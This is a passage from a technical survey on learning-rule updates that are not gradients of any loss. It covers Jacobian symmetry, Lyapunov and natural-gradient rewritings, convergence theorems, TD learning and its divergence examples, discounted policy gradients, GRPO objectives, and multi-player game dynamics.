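The flow still describes such a run well for a while. With b = 1 and η = 0.01, the distance grows by about 3% per turn and by 65% over 100 units of time. Decaying steps stop the growth, but the iterates still do not converge. With b = 1 and ηₖ = 1/k, they end up circling at 1.92 times their starting distance.

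### What each part of the Jacobian does

Any Jacobian J is the sum of a symmetric part S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(J − Jᵀ). Take two solutions of the flow separated by a tiny displacement δ. The displacement changes at the rate Jδ, so

d‖δ‖²/dt = 2δᵀJδ = 2δᵀSδ

The antisymmetric part A drops out because δᵀAδ equals its own negative and is therefore zero. At any moment, S alone determines whether the two solutions approach each other or separate, while A turns the displacement between them. In the planar field, S is −a times the identity matrix and A depends only on b. In gradient flow, S is −H and A is zero.

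The error theorem that Elkabetz and Cohen apply to GD holds for any smooth field, and the growth rate it uses for errors from earlier steps is the largest eigenvalue of S. Rotation does not amplify those errors, but it makes the error added at each step larger because the field changes more along the step. For the planar field, starting at distance r from the origin, the theorem implies that the steps stay within ηr(a² + b²)/a of the flow as long as η is in the stable range.

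Over longer times A also matters, because it can turn a displacement from a direction in which S stretches it to one in which S shrinks it.

### Conditions that guarantee convergence

A Lyapunov function can replace a potential in a convergence proof. *Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria* (2025) presents Lyapunov's theorem for a function E with a strict minimum at a zero of F. If E never increases along the flow, solutions that start near the zero stay near it. If E also strictly decreases at every other nearby point, they converge to it. Finding E is difficult because there is no general recipe for nonlinear fields.

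A condition on S avoids the search. Suppose that for some positive number c,

δᵀSδ ≤ −c‖δ‖²

at every point and for every δ. Any two solutions then approach each other at least as fast as exp(−ct), F has exactly one zero, and the squared distance to that zero is a Lyapunov function. The number c has to be the same everywhere. In one dimension, F(θ) = −exp(θ) has a negative slope at every point but no zero, and its flow runs off to minus infinity.

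The condition also gives a safe step size. Let F change by at most ℓ per unit of distance. If two points differ by δ and their field values by ΔF, one step changes their squared distance to

‖δ‖² + 2η δ·ΔF + η²‖ΔF‖² ≤ (1 − 2ηc + η²ℓ²)‖δ‖²

The steps therefore converge whenever η < 2c/ℓ². For the planar field, c = a and ℓ² = a² + b², which gives the limit found above. If F has a potential, the limit rises to 2/ℓ, whatever the value of c. With ℓ = 1 and c = 0.01, the guarantee covers step sizes below 2 for a gradient field, but only below 0.02 for fields in general.

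Benaïm's theorem extends these conclusions from the flow to noisy runs with decaying steps, as long as the iterates stay bounded. For GD, however, the condition on S amounts to strong convexity of the loss, which the losses of deep networks do not satisfy. The condition is more useful for linear models, including some forms of temporal-difference learning.

### Zeros that are not minima

Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, show that for gradient flow on an analytic loss, the stable zeros of F are exactly the local minima. If the loss is smooth but not analytic, a local minimum can be unstable, and a stable zero need not be a local minimum.

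Without a potential, the link fails even for the simplest formulas. The loss f = ½(3y² − x²) has a saddle at the origin, and its gradient flow escapes along x. Adding a rotation of strength 2 gives

F(x, y) = (x − 2y, 2x − 3y)

Both eigenvalues of the flow's Jacobian are −1, so the flow converges to the saddle from every starting point. S stretches displacements along x but shrinks them faster along y, and the rotation keeps turning them from the x direction into the y direction.

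This field does have a Lyapunov function, E = ½(7x² − 8xy + 3y²), which falls at the rate x² + y². The origin is the minimum of E, but E has little to do with the loss f that training was meant to lower. Every stable linear field has a quadratic Lyapunov function of this kind, which can be found by solving a set of linear equations. In the planar field with a = 0, the origin is a zero of F but does not attract nearby solutions. They move in circles around it, so no function strictly decreases along them.

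A rule can also do the opposite and move away from a minimum of the loss. *Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025) studies rules that reverse the sign of the gradient for some of the weights. The motivation comes from the brain, where the same local signals can strengthen one synapse and weaken another.

One of their examples is the two-layer loss L = ½(uv − 1)² with the sign reversed for v. With r = uv − 1 as before, the flow is

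du/dt = −rv, dv/dt = ru

This flow has the same zeros as gradient flow, but it conserves u² + v², so it moves along circles. The loss changes at the rate (u² − v²)r², so solutions of uv = 1 with |v| > |u| attract the flow, and those with |u| > |v| repel it. If u² + v² is below 2, the circle never meets the curve uv = 1, and the flow keeps circling without converging.

When the altered flow starts from u = 2 and v = 0, the loss rises from 0.5 to 4.5 before falling to zero near (−0.52, −1.93). Such a temporary rise can be useful, since gradient flow from any start with u = −v ends at the saddle at the origin, while the altered flow reaches a solution if it starts far enough from it.

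For wide linear networks with one hidden layer, Ninou and colleagues calculated how many signs can be reversed before the solutions become unstable. When the reversed weights lead into the hidden layer, the solutions become unstable once the number of inputs exceeds about 0.3 times the number of hidden units, almost regardless of how many weights are reversed. When the reversed weights lead out of the hidden layer, the solutions can remain stable only if at most half are reversed. Beyond the limit, some architectures trained chaotically and performed badly. In certain nonlinear networks, reversed signs sped up learning. The calculation assumes uncorrelated inputs and random weights at the solution, so the thresholds may not apply to trained networks.

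### Writing an improving rule as a gradient

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, argue that rules without a potential are closer to gradient descent than they look. If F lowers a loss L at some point, there is a symmetric positive definite matrix M for which

F = −M⁻¹∇L

This is natural gradient descent, which is steepest descent with the length of a small move v measured as √(vᵀMv) instead of the ordinary √(vᵀv). The matrix M is called a metric and can vary from point to point.

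Constructing M takes only linear algebra. Write d = −∇L for the direction of steepest descent. The loss falls at the rate d·F, which is positive by assumption. For any positive number α, let

M = ddᵀ/(d·F) + α(I − FFᵀ/‖F‖²)

The first term of M maps F to d and the second maps it to zero, so MF = d as required. For any vector v, vᵀMv is (v·d)²/(d·F) plus α times the squared length of the part of v perpendicular to F. Both terms are zero only if v is parallel to F and perpendicular to d. Because d·F is positive, no nonzero v meets both conditions, so M is positive definite.

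Suppose the planar field has a = b = 1 and L is half the squared distance to the origin. At the point (1, 0), d = (−1, 0) and F = (−1, 1). With α = 1, the rows of M are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so multiplying F by M gives (−1, 0), which equals d. At (0, 1), the rows of M are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5).

Shoji and colleagues also calculate how distorted the metric has to be. Let ψ be the angle between F and d. Among all valid choices of M, the smallest possible ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue is

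(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|)

For the planar field this is 5.8 when a = b = 1 and 402 when a = 0.1 and b = 1. It grows without limit as a approaches zero, and at a = 0 no metric exists for this loss.

The result cannot prove that a rule converges, because the construction divides by d·F, the improvement that a proof would have to establish. Shoji and colleagues tested it by training a small network on MNIST with feedback alignment, which replaces some of the weights in backpropagation with fixed random ones, and computing M from the updates. The computed M describes a run that was already improving and would not have let them predict the improvement.

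Even a rule with a valid M at every moment can fail to converge to a critical point. On the loss θ²/2, the rule dθ/dt = −exp(−t)θ has the metric M = exp(t), and the loss always decreases, but θ approaches 0.37 times its starting value instead of 0. Ruling this out requires an upper bound on the eigenvalues of M.

Shoji and colleagues allow the loss to rise temporarily by replacing it with its average over a time window. In the sign-reversed run from (2, 0), the loss returns to its starting value after 0.76 units of time, so any longer window gives an average that always falls. No window gives such an average for the runs that circle forever.

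*A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* had already announced part of this result, a common form for flows with a Lyapunov function and flows with a conserved quantity. Shoji and colleagues prove that every valid M has the form they give, and they extend the result to discrete and noisy rules. For discrete steps, the matrix multiplies the ordinary gradient only if η is small enough.

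The rewriting shows that whether an update is a gradient depends on how one measures length. If a quadratic loss has a Hessian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the second parameter's step size is four times the first's, the update's Jacobian has rows (−2, −1) and (−4, −8) and fails the symmetry test. But changing the second parameter's units turns the rule into ordinary gradient descent.

A change of units cannot remove the rotation from the planar field. If the metric M varies continuously near a zero of F and the loss is smooth, the Jacobian at the zero is −M⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian of the loss. The product of a positive definite matrix and a symmetric one has only real eigenvalues, but the planar field's eigenvalues are −a ± ib. Any metric that makes this field the gradient flow of a smooth loss must therefore be discontinuous at the origin. The metric above is discontinuous there because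 it is constant along each ray from the origin but differs between the rays through (1, 0) and (0, 1). Complex eigenvalues at a zero are a better sign than an asymmetric Jacobian of rotation that a change of units cannot remove.

### Gradient flows that never settle

A potential does not guarantee convergence either. In 1944, Curry described a loss with a gully that winds infinitely often around a circle of minima. Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, give an explicit formula for such a "Mexican hat". In polar coordinates (r, φ), for r < 1, the loss is

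exp(−1/(1 − r²)) · [1 − q sin(φ − 1/(1 − r²))], with q = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴)

and for r ≥ 1 it is zero. The function has derivatives of every order. One of its gradient-flow paths is φ = 1/(1 − r²), along which the sine is zero and the loss is exp(−φ). The loss falls at every moment, but φ grows without limit as r approaches 1, so the path winds around the whole circle forever. Near the circle, φ grows like the logarithm of time, so each turn takes far longer than the one before, as on the cycle with decaying steps.

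Łojasiewicz's theorem, mentioned earlier, rules this out for analytic losses. It rests on an inequality that every analytic loss satisfies near any point θ*:

‖∇L(θ)‖ ≥ C |L(θ) − L(θ*)|ᵖ

for some C > 0 and some p that is at least 0 but less than 1. The gradient therefore cannot become too small before the loss has almost reached its final value.

To see why this forces convergence, shift the loss so that L(θ*) = 0, where θ* is a point that the path keeps returning close to. Gradient flow moves at the speed ‖∇L‖, so

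d(L^(1 − p))/dt = −(1 − p) L⁻ᵖ ‖∇L‖² ≤ −(1 − p) C × speed

Integrating shows that the remaining length of the path is at most L^(1 − p)/((1 − p)C). Once the path is close enough to θ*, this length is too short for the path to leave the neighborhood of θ*. For example, if L = θ⁴, then p = ¾ and C = 4, so the bound equals |θ|, the distance to the minimum.

Along the winding path of the Mexican hat, the gradient's magnitude is almost equal to the loss. This corresponds to p = 1, just outside the permitted range, where the bound on the path's length becomes infinite.

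The argument also works for some paths that do not follow the gradient. Absil and colleagues prove that, for an analytic loss, a path either goes to infinity or converges to a single point if it meets two conditions. The angle between its velocity and −∇L must stay below a right angle by a fixed margin, and the path must not move while the loss is constant. This result covers many fields without a potential, including the planar field for any positive a. The angle is ψ in Shoji and colleagues' formula, so the margin limits how distorted the best metric may be. The limit point need not be a critical point, as the rule with the factor exp(−t) shows.

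Absil and colleagues prove a similar theorem for discrete steps. It requires each step to lower the loss by at least a fixed fraction of the product of the gradient's length and the step's length. GD meets this condition when η is safely below 2/β, where β bounds the curvature. At the edge of stability the loss rises on some steps, so the theorem does not apply.

*A convex function satisfying the Lojasiewicz inequality but failing the gradient conjecture* (2021) constructs a smooth convex loss whose gradient-flow paths all spiral endlessly around the minimum as they converge to it.

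With cross-entropy loss, the weights often grow forever instead of converging, but their direction may still converge. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) adapts the Mexican hat function to build a smooth model whose weights never settle on a direction.

Such examples need unusual functions. *On the gradient conjecture at infinity* (Do, Jentzen and Kuckuck, 2026) proves that if the loss is continuously differentiable and "definable", the path of gradient flow turns through only a finite total angle, as seen from any fixed point. Definable functions include those built from finitely many additions, multiplications, exponentials and logarithms, but not functions that oscillate forever, such as the sine. The result holds whether the path converges or goes to infinity. It applies to network training with many common smooth activations and losses, so the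 direction of the weights always converges in those cases.

By contrast, trajectories of the planar field turn through an infinite angle as they spiral in, even though the field is linear. Endless spiralling under the flow is therefore evidence that the update is not the gradient of any ordinary loss function.

### Networks with kinks

The theorem of Do and colleagues requires a continuous gradient, which excludes networks with rectified linear units. Although the loss of such a network has an ordinary gradient almost everywhere, an analysis cannot simply ignore the kinks. The network can evaluate a unit exactly at its kink with positive probability, even when its weights are drawn from a continuous distribution.

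Bolte and Pauwels measured how often random networks without bias terms evaluate a unit at zero, where the usual chain rule has no meaning. For some architectures, the probability was clearly above zero. This happens because the next layer receives only zeros when every unit in a layer is off. With two units per layer, both are off a quarter of the time at each layer, so a ten-layer network evaluates a unit at zero in over 90% of draws. This is extremely rare in wide layers, but a proof still cannot rely on the usual chain rule.

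Their conservative set-valued fields supply a replacement. Let D be such a field for a loss L. Along any sufficiently regular path θ(t), at almost every time,

dL/dt = v · dθ/dt for every v in D(θ)

Every value in D(θ) gives the same rate of change, so which one backpropagation returns at a kink does not matter. If the path follows −v for some v in D(θ), the loss falls at the rate ‖v‖², just as in the smooth case.

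Bolte and Pauwels also prove a version of Łojasiewicz's inequality for definable fields of this kind, so every bounded path of the corresponding flow has finite length and converges to a single point. The result covers networks with rectified linear units and squared-error loss, and nearly all architectures used in practice.

The guarantee is weaker for minibatch SGD. If the step sizes decay suitably and the iterates stay bounded, then with probability one the iterates approach the set of points that are critical for backpropagation. Bolte and Pauwels conjecture that they converge to a single point.

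Some of these critical points are artefacts of how software handles kinks. For example, relu(θ) − relu(−θ), where relu is the rectified linear unit, equals θ, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But software that sets the slope of relu at zero to 0 returns a gradient of 0 at θ = 0, and a run that lands exactly there stops.

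## Value learning and policy gradients in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through states, chooses actions and collects rewards. Two basic methods use updates that look like gradient steps but in general are not the gradient of any function. One learns to predict future rewards, and the other adjusts the agent's behaviour to earn more of them.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state s under a fixed policy is the expected sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

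V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The value V(s) of a state s satisfies the Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses this equation to learn from single moves. Let V_θ be a model that predicts values. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the simplest version, TD(0), makes the update

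θ ← θ + η[r + γV_θ(s′) − V_θ(s)] ∇V_θ(s)

The temporal-difference (TD) update moves the prediction V_θ(s) towards the target r + γV_θ(s′). This target is called "bootstrapped" because it contains one of the model's own predictions, V_θ(s′). The TD error is the target minus the prediction. The update is a gradient step on half the squared TD error with the target held constant, which is called a semi-gradient update.

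Differentiating the target as well would give the true gradient of the squared TD error. But when the next state is random, this error also includes the random variation of the target, so minimising it generally gives the wrong values.

### The average TD update

Suppose the predictions are linear, V_θ = Φθ, where each row of the matrix Φ holds the features of one state. Let P hold the probabilities of moving between states, let R hold the expected reward in each state, and let the diagonal matrix D hold the share of updates that each state receives. The average update is then

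ΦᵀD(R + γPΦθ − Φθ) = b − Aθ, with b = ΦᵀDR and A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ

From here on, A means this matrix, not the antisymmetric part of a Jacobian. The Jacobian of the average update is −A, so the update has a potential only if A is symmetric. The part of A without P is always symmetric. The other part contains DP, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the frequency of moves from s to s′. Moves from s′ to s may be rarer or never happen, so A is generally asymmetric.

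Take three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle, 1→2→3→1, with γ = 0.9 and one parameter per state. Each state receives a third of the updates, and A has the rows

(0.333, −0.3, 0), (0, 0.333, −0.3), (−0.3, 0, 0.333)

The matrix A is not symmetric, because its entry in row 1, column 2 is −0.3 and its entry in row 2, column 1 is 0. Its eigenvalues are 0.033 and 0.483 ± 0.260i. Because two of them are complex, no change of units could turn this update into gradient descent on a smooth loss.

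Learning still converges because all three eigenvalues have positive real parts. The rotation is hardly visible because the rotating part of the error shrinks by a factor of about 120,000 during each turn. The average updates converge for any step size below 3.2.

### Why learning from the policy's own data converges

Let θ* be the zero of the average update, let x = θ − θ*, and let e = Φx be the resulting error in the predicted values. Along the flow, the squared distance to θ* changes at the rate −2xᵀAx, where

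xᵀAx = E[e(s)²] − γE[e(s)e(s′)]

The product e(s)e(s′) is at most the average of e(s)² and e(s′)². If the data come from a long run of the policy itself, s and s′ have the same distribution, because each state the agent arrives in is also the next one it leaves. Both squares then have the same average, which gives

xᵀAx ≥ (1 − γ)E[e(s)²]

The squared distance therefore always falls, which is the previous section's condition on the symmetric part of the Jacobian. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used this argument in 1997 to prove that linear TD(0) converges with probability one when the features are linearly independent and the step sizes decay suitably. The limit may not be the best fit the features allow, but its root-mean-square error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest possible, or 2.3 times at γ = 0.9.

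Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, replace the inequality with an exact formula:

xᵀAx = (1 − γ)E[e(s)²] + (γ/2)E[(e(s′) − e(s))²]

The right-hand side, f(θ), has gradient (A + Aᵀ)x, so −½∇f is the TD update with its antisymmetric part removed. Because the removed part is perpendicular to x, TD(0) and gradient descent on ½f make the same progress towards θ* from any given point. Liu and Olshevsky call the TD update a splitting of the gradient of f. The result guarantees that the distance to θ* falls steadily, but not that f does.

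The formula also explains the two speeds in the three-state example. If all three predictions are too high by the same amount, the second term of f is zero and the error shrinks at the slow rate of 0.033. Errors that sum to zero across the states shrink at the faster rate of 0.483. Liu and Olshevsky use this to improve the known error bounds, which grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). In their bound, errors in the differences between states' values no longer grow this way. They also propose estimating the average value separately, by dividing the average reward by 1 − γ.

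A chain of states is reversible if the agent moves from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s. For a reversible chain, DP is symmetric and TD(0) is exactly gradient descent on ½f. Liu and Olshevsky attribute this result to Ollivier. If the agent in the example moved in either direction around the cycle with equal probability, the rotation would disappear and the rates would stay at 0.033 and 0.483.

### Divergence with and without a potential

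The proof fails when the updates do not follow the policy's own state frequencies. In a standard example, the model has one parameter and predicts θ for the first state and 2θ for the second. The agent moves from the first state to the second, and all rewards are zero, so the correct parameter is θ = 0. Updating only the first state gives

θ ← θ + η(2γθ − θ) = [1 + η(2γ − 1)]θ

If γ is above ½, raising the prediction for the first state raises its target by more, so θ grows without limit. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, θ grows by a factor of about 2,200 in 100 updates.

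This field does have a potential, (γ − ½)θ², and the updates climb it, so the lack of a potential cannot cause TD learning to diverge. The cause is the mismatch between s and s′: every update starts in the first state and bootstraps from the second. If the second state led back to the first and also received updates, learning with γ = 0.9 would diverge only if the first state received more than 73% of the updates.

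This kind of mismatch is common because agents often learn off-policy, meaning that they learn about one policy from data collected by another. Baird gave the best-known example of the resulting divergence in 1995. A common version has seven states, eight parameters and no rewards. The policy being evaluated always moves to the seventh state and stays there, but the updates are spread evenly over all seven states. The model predicts a value of 2θᵢ + θ₈ for state i, where i runs from 1 to 6, and θ₇ + 2θ₈ for the seventh state, so setting all parameters to zero gives the correct values.

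The average updates nevertheless diverge once γ exceeds 15/17, or about 0.88. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the fastest-growing error increases elevenfold per thousand average updates. This calculation has no sampling noise, and smaller steps slow the growth without stopping it. Unlike the one-parameter field, this one is not the gradient of any function. But if each state were updated as often as the policy visits it in the long run, every update would be in the seventh state, and its prediction would converge.

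### Gradient-TD methods

Gradient-TD methods avoid this divergence by descending a real loss, which measures how far the average TD update is from zero:

½(b − Aθ)ᵀC⁻¹(b − Aθ), with C = ΦᵀDΦ

The negative gradient of the loss is AᵀC⁻¹(b − Aθ). If A and C are invertible, the loss is strictly convex and the flow converges, whichever policy collected the data. In the one-parameter example with γ = 0.9, θ now shrinks at a rate of 0.64.

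A single move does not give an unbiased estimate of this gradient, because the formula multiplies averages together. One version, GTD2, therefore learns a second vector w that estimates C⁻¹(b − Aθ). Write φ and φ′ for the features of s and s′, and δ for the TD error. The updates are

w ← w + β(δ − φ·w)φ

θ ← θ + η(φ − γφ′)(φ·w)

where β is a second step size. With off-policy data, each move also needs a weight that corrects for the difference between the two policies.

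The θ update follows the gradient of the loss only when w has converged for the current θ. The Jacobian of the joint update has Aᵀ in one off-diagonal block and −A in the other, so it is not symmetric and the joint update is not the gradient of any function. The joint update has the same form as a game in which one player chooses θ to minimize a function and the other chooses w to maximize it.

Descending a loss can also be slower than TD(0). In the three-state cycle, an error shared by all the states shrinks at a rate of 0.0033 under the exact gradient flow and 0.033 under TD(0), because squaring the TD update also squares the small factor 1 − γ. When the data come from the policy itself, TD(0) already converges, and the potential brings no benefit in this example.

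### Two-layer networks

The convergence proof for TD(0) assumes that predictions are linear in the parameters. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that TD can diverge with a nonlinear model, even when the data come from the policy being evaluated.

In *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026) prove convergence for two-layer networks in the mean-field limit, where the network has infinitely many hidden units and a probability distribution describes their parameters. They add weight decay and random noise to the average TD update, and τ sets the noise strength.

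If the target were frozen, training would be an ordinary regression problem, and the distribution of units would approach a unique solution at a rate ρτ, where ρ measures how quickly the noisy dynamics settle. In TD learning the target moves as the network changes, and a constant ℓ bounds the effect of that movement. If ρτ > ℓ, the network approaches the solution for its current target faster than the target can move away. Settai and colleagues prove, without relying on a potential, that the distribution then converges to a single fixed point, with an error that shrinks like exp(−(ρτ − ℓ)t).

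The added noise and weight decay also shift the fixed point away from the true values. If some distribution q of hidden units represents the true values exactly, the root-mean-square error at the fixed point is at most

√(τK/(1 − γ))

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between q and a Gaussian with variance τ/λ. The number λ is the strength of the weight decay. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 10√(τK). Settai and colleagues extend the convergence result to a form of off-policy Q-learning, which learns the values of actions. Their theorems do not cover ordinary TD training, which has finite width and usually no added noise.

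### The policy gradient and its missing discount

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. Let π_θ(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking that action. The gradient of the expected discounted return from the start of an episode is

E[Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)]

The factor γᵗ gives little weight to decisions late in an episode. At γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 has a weight of 0.007. Most implementations drop this factor but keep the discount inside Q. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all omit γᵗ. Only one of the eight accompanying papers pointed out the change.

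Nota and Thomas show that the update without γᵗ can be written as

F(θ) = Σₛ d(s)∇V(s), with d(s) = Pr(s₀ = s) + (1 − γ) Σₜ≥₁ Pr(sₜ = s)

The weights d(s) depend on the policy, because the policy affects which states the agent visits. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) shows that Σₛ d(s)V(s) equals the undiscounted return for every γ. The gradient of this sum is F plus Σₛ V(s)∇d(s). The usual update leaves out the second term, treating the state weights as constants, so it is a semi-gradient of the undiscounted return.

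To prove that F need not be the gradient of any function, Nota and Thomas use a task with two decisions. In the first state, one action leads to the second state and the other ends the episode. In the second state, one action earns a reward of 1, the other earns nothing, and the episode ends either way. The agent chooses the better action with probability p₁ in the first state and p₂ in the second, where pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−θᵢ)). The update is

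F = (γp₁(1 − p₁)p₂, p₁p₂(1 − p₂))

The derivative of the first component of F with respect to θ₂ is γc, and the derivative of the second with respect to θ₁ is c, where c = p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂). These derivatives differ at every point when γ is below 1, so F is not the gradient of a function on any region, however small.

F is not the gradient of any function, but this is harmless in this task. The undiscounted return is p₁p₂, and F is its gradient with the first component multiplied by γ. F therefore always increases the return for any γ above zero, and rescaling θ₁ would make F an exact gradient.

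### An update that reaches the worst policy

A second example from Nota and Thomas has a much worse outcome. The agent makes two decisions that affect its rewards, and a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in both. Action 1 earns 1 at the first decision and −2 at the second, followed by a delayed reward of 100. Action 2 earns the opposite amounts, −1, 2 and −100. Always choosing action 1 is best whether you count only the first reward or all of them.

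With γ = 0, neither decision gets credit for the delayed reward. The first contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p). The total is negative, so p falls towards zero, and the policy approaches the worst possible one by both measures. The true gradient for γ = 0 would use only the first decision and push p towards 1.

This update has a potential, −2p, because there is only one parameter. As in the one-parameter TD example, the update still fails because it climbs the wrong function. In this small task, any γ above 0.01 would reverse the outcome, but Nota and Thomas say that longer tasks can cause the same problem at γ = 0.99 or higher. Their examples require some states to share parameters, as they do in a neural network.

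Nota proves that, for tasks with finitely many states and a fixed maximum length, F differs from the undiscounted gradient by at most a constant times 1 − γ, so the error shrinks as γ approaches 1. If the step sizes meet the Robbins–Monro conditions and 1 − γ falls at least in proportion to them, the gradient of the undiscounted return goes to zero, since bounded rewards rule out the only alternative, that the return grows without limit. The proof also assumes a limit on how quickly the policy changes with its parameters, and Nota notes that standard neural networks rarely satisfy this assumption.

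At γ = 1, d(s) is the distribution of starting states, which does not depend on θ, so F is the gradient of the undiscounted return. Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses this setting, with one reward for the whole response. Whether these updates are the gradient of an objective then depends only on how the algorithms process the rewards.

### Objectives for language-model updates

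Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for training language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses, and a checker or another model gives each response yᵢ a reward Rᵢ. GRPO computes the advantage Zᵢ by subtracting the group's mean reward from Rᵢ and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update is the average of Zᵢ∇log π_θ(yᵢ) over the group.

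If the rewards are only 0 or 1, the average update is the gradient of a function. Davis and Recht (2025) prove this in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* by fixing the other responses in the group and averaging over one. Let p be the probability of a correct response. The average is then ∇p multiplied by the difference between the advantage of a correct response and that of a wrong one. Averaging this difference over the other responses gives a function κ(p). The average update is therefore κ(p)∇p, which is the gradient of the antiderivative of κ evaluated at p. The sum of these gradients over many prompts is also a gradient.

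For large groups, κ(p) approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the objective for each prompt approaches 2 arcsin √p. A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time then gets about five times the weight of one it solves half the time. In groups of eight, the ratio is only about 1.4, because all eight responses to the harder prompt are usually wrong, which makes the update zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the exact formula for finite groups and shows that leaving out the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, makes the objective p itself, up to a constant factor.

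Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to p. The objectives all increase with p, so a model flexible enough to solve every prompt would have the same optimum under each.

These results describe an idealised version of GRPO. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) derives the same arcsine objective. It assumes that the responses come from the current model and that GRPO's limit on large policy changes is inactive, and it ignores the penalty for moving away from a reference model. The original GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, so the average update depends on response lengths as well as on p, and in general it is not the gradient of any function, even with binary rewards.

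For a single prompt and large groups, the update approaches ∇m/σ, where m is the mean reward and σ is the reward's standard deviation. With binary rewards, m determines σ, so the update is the gradient of a function of m. With three or more reward levels, two policies can have the same mean but different standard deviations, so the update generally has no potential. It is still a positive multiple of ∇m, so the mean reward for that prompt never falls along the flow. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also interprets the division by σ as a varying step size. With many prompts, this factor differs between prompts, so the guarantee does not extend to the average reward.

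Small groups can also change the direction for a single prompt. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, consider rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and groups of two. The better response always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between their rewards. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, had already shown that groups of two amount to pairwise comparisons. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two lower rewards. In these coordinates the average update is

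(−(1 + p₂), −(1 − p₁))

The two cross-derivatives are −1 and 1. Because they differ, the update is not the gradient of any function. If the model has a separate adjustable score for each of three responses, one per reward, the mean reward still always rises along the flow.

That is not true for every set of rewards. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 100, and the model gives them with probabilities of 10%, 89% and 1%. The middle response wins more comparisons than it loses, so GRPO makes it more likely and the best response less likely, and the mean reward falls for a time. *GradAlign* (2026) gives another example with three actions in which dividing by the standard deviation changes the update's average direction.

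Patel and colleagues restore a potential by splitting a graded reward into yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is at least 2 and whether it is at least 3. Their method, ODRPO, computes a separate GRPO advantage for each question and adds them up. For large groups, the objective is then a sum of arcsine terms, one for each threshold.

Patel and colleagues tested ODRPO on a 7-billion-parameter language model, using rewards from 1 to 10 assigned by another language model. The average score on three benchmarks was 0.469 with GRPO, 0.478 with ODRPO when the thresholds had equal weights, and 0.481 with ODRPO when the weights depended on the group's median reward. But they also normalised the advantages across each batch, and they acknowledge that both this step and the median-based weights invalidate the argument for a potential. The gains may come from making training less sensitive to noisy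 ratings, which was the method's main purpose.

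## Several learners with different losses

When several learners train together, each on its own loss, the joint update usually has no potential, even though every learner follows a true gradient. Game theory calls the learners players. Suppose player 1 controls the parameters x and has the loss ℓ₁(x, y), while player 2 controls y and has the loss ℓ₂(x, y). In simultaneous gradient descent, both players step at once, and each uses only the gradient with respect to its own parameters:

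x ← x − η∇_x ℓ₁(x, y)

y ← y − η∇_y ℓ₂(x, y)

The update field F joins −∇_x ℓ₁ and −∇_y ℓ₂ into one vector, and its Jacobian J has four blocks.

| | Derivative in x | Derivative in y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's direction | −∇²_xx ℓ₁ | −∇²_xy ℓ₁ |
| Player 2's direction | −∇²_yx ℓ₂ | −∇²_yy ℓ₂ |

The diagonal blocks of J are symmetric because each is the negative of a Hessian. The off-diagonal blocks come from different losses, so J is symmetric only if ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ have the same mixed derivatives in x and y. Then ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ splits into a(x) + b(y), and both players descend the single function ℓ₂ + a(x). Monderer and Shapley introduced such games as potential games in 1996.

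Opposed losses can still have a potential. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) gives the example ℓ₁ = x² + y² and ℓ₂ = −(x² + y²). These losses sum to zero, but their mixed derivatives are also zero, so both players descend x² − y².

Letcher (2020) points out in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* that simultaneous gradient descent can produce any continuous vector field F. The construction treats each parameter as a separate player whose loss is minus the integral of its component of F over that parameter. A convergence theorem for games therefore has to restrict the losses.

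### Games that only rotate

A simple game without a potential has ℓ₁ = xy and ℓ₂ = −xy, so player 1 minimises xy over x and player 2 maximises it over y. The update field is (−y, x), which is the earlier planar field with a = 0 and b = 1, so the flow circles the origin while discrete steps spiral outwards.

Rock–paper–scissors gives a nonlinear example. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the fractions of a population that play rock, paper and scissors. In replicator dynamics, each fraction grows in proportion to its size and to how much its payoff exceeds the average. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, rock earns p₃ − p₂ and the average payoff is zero, so

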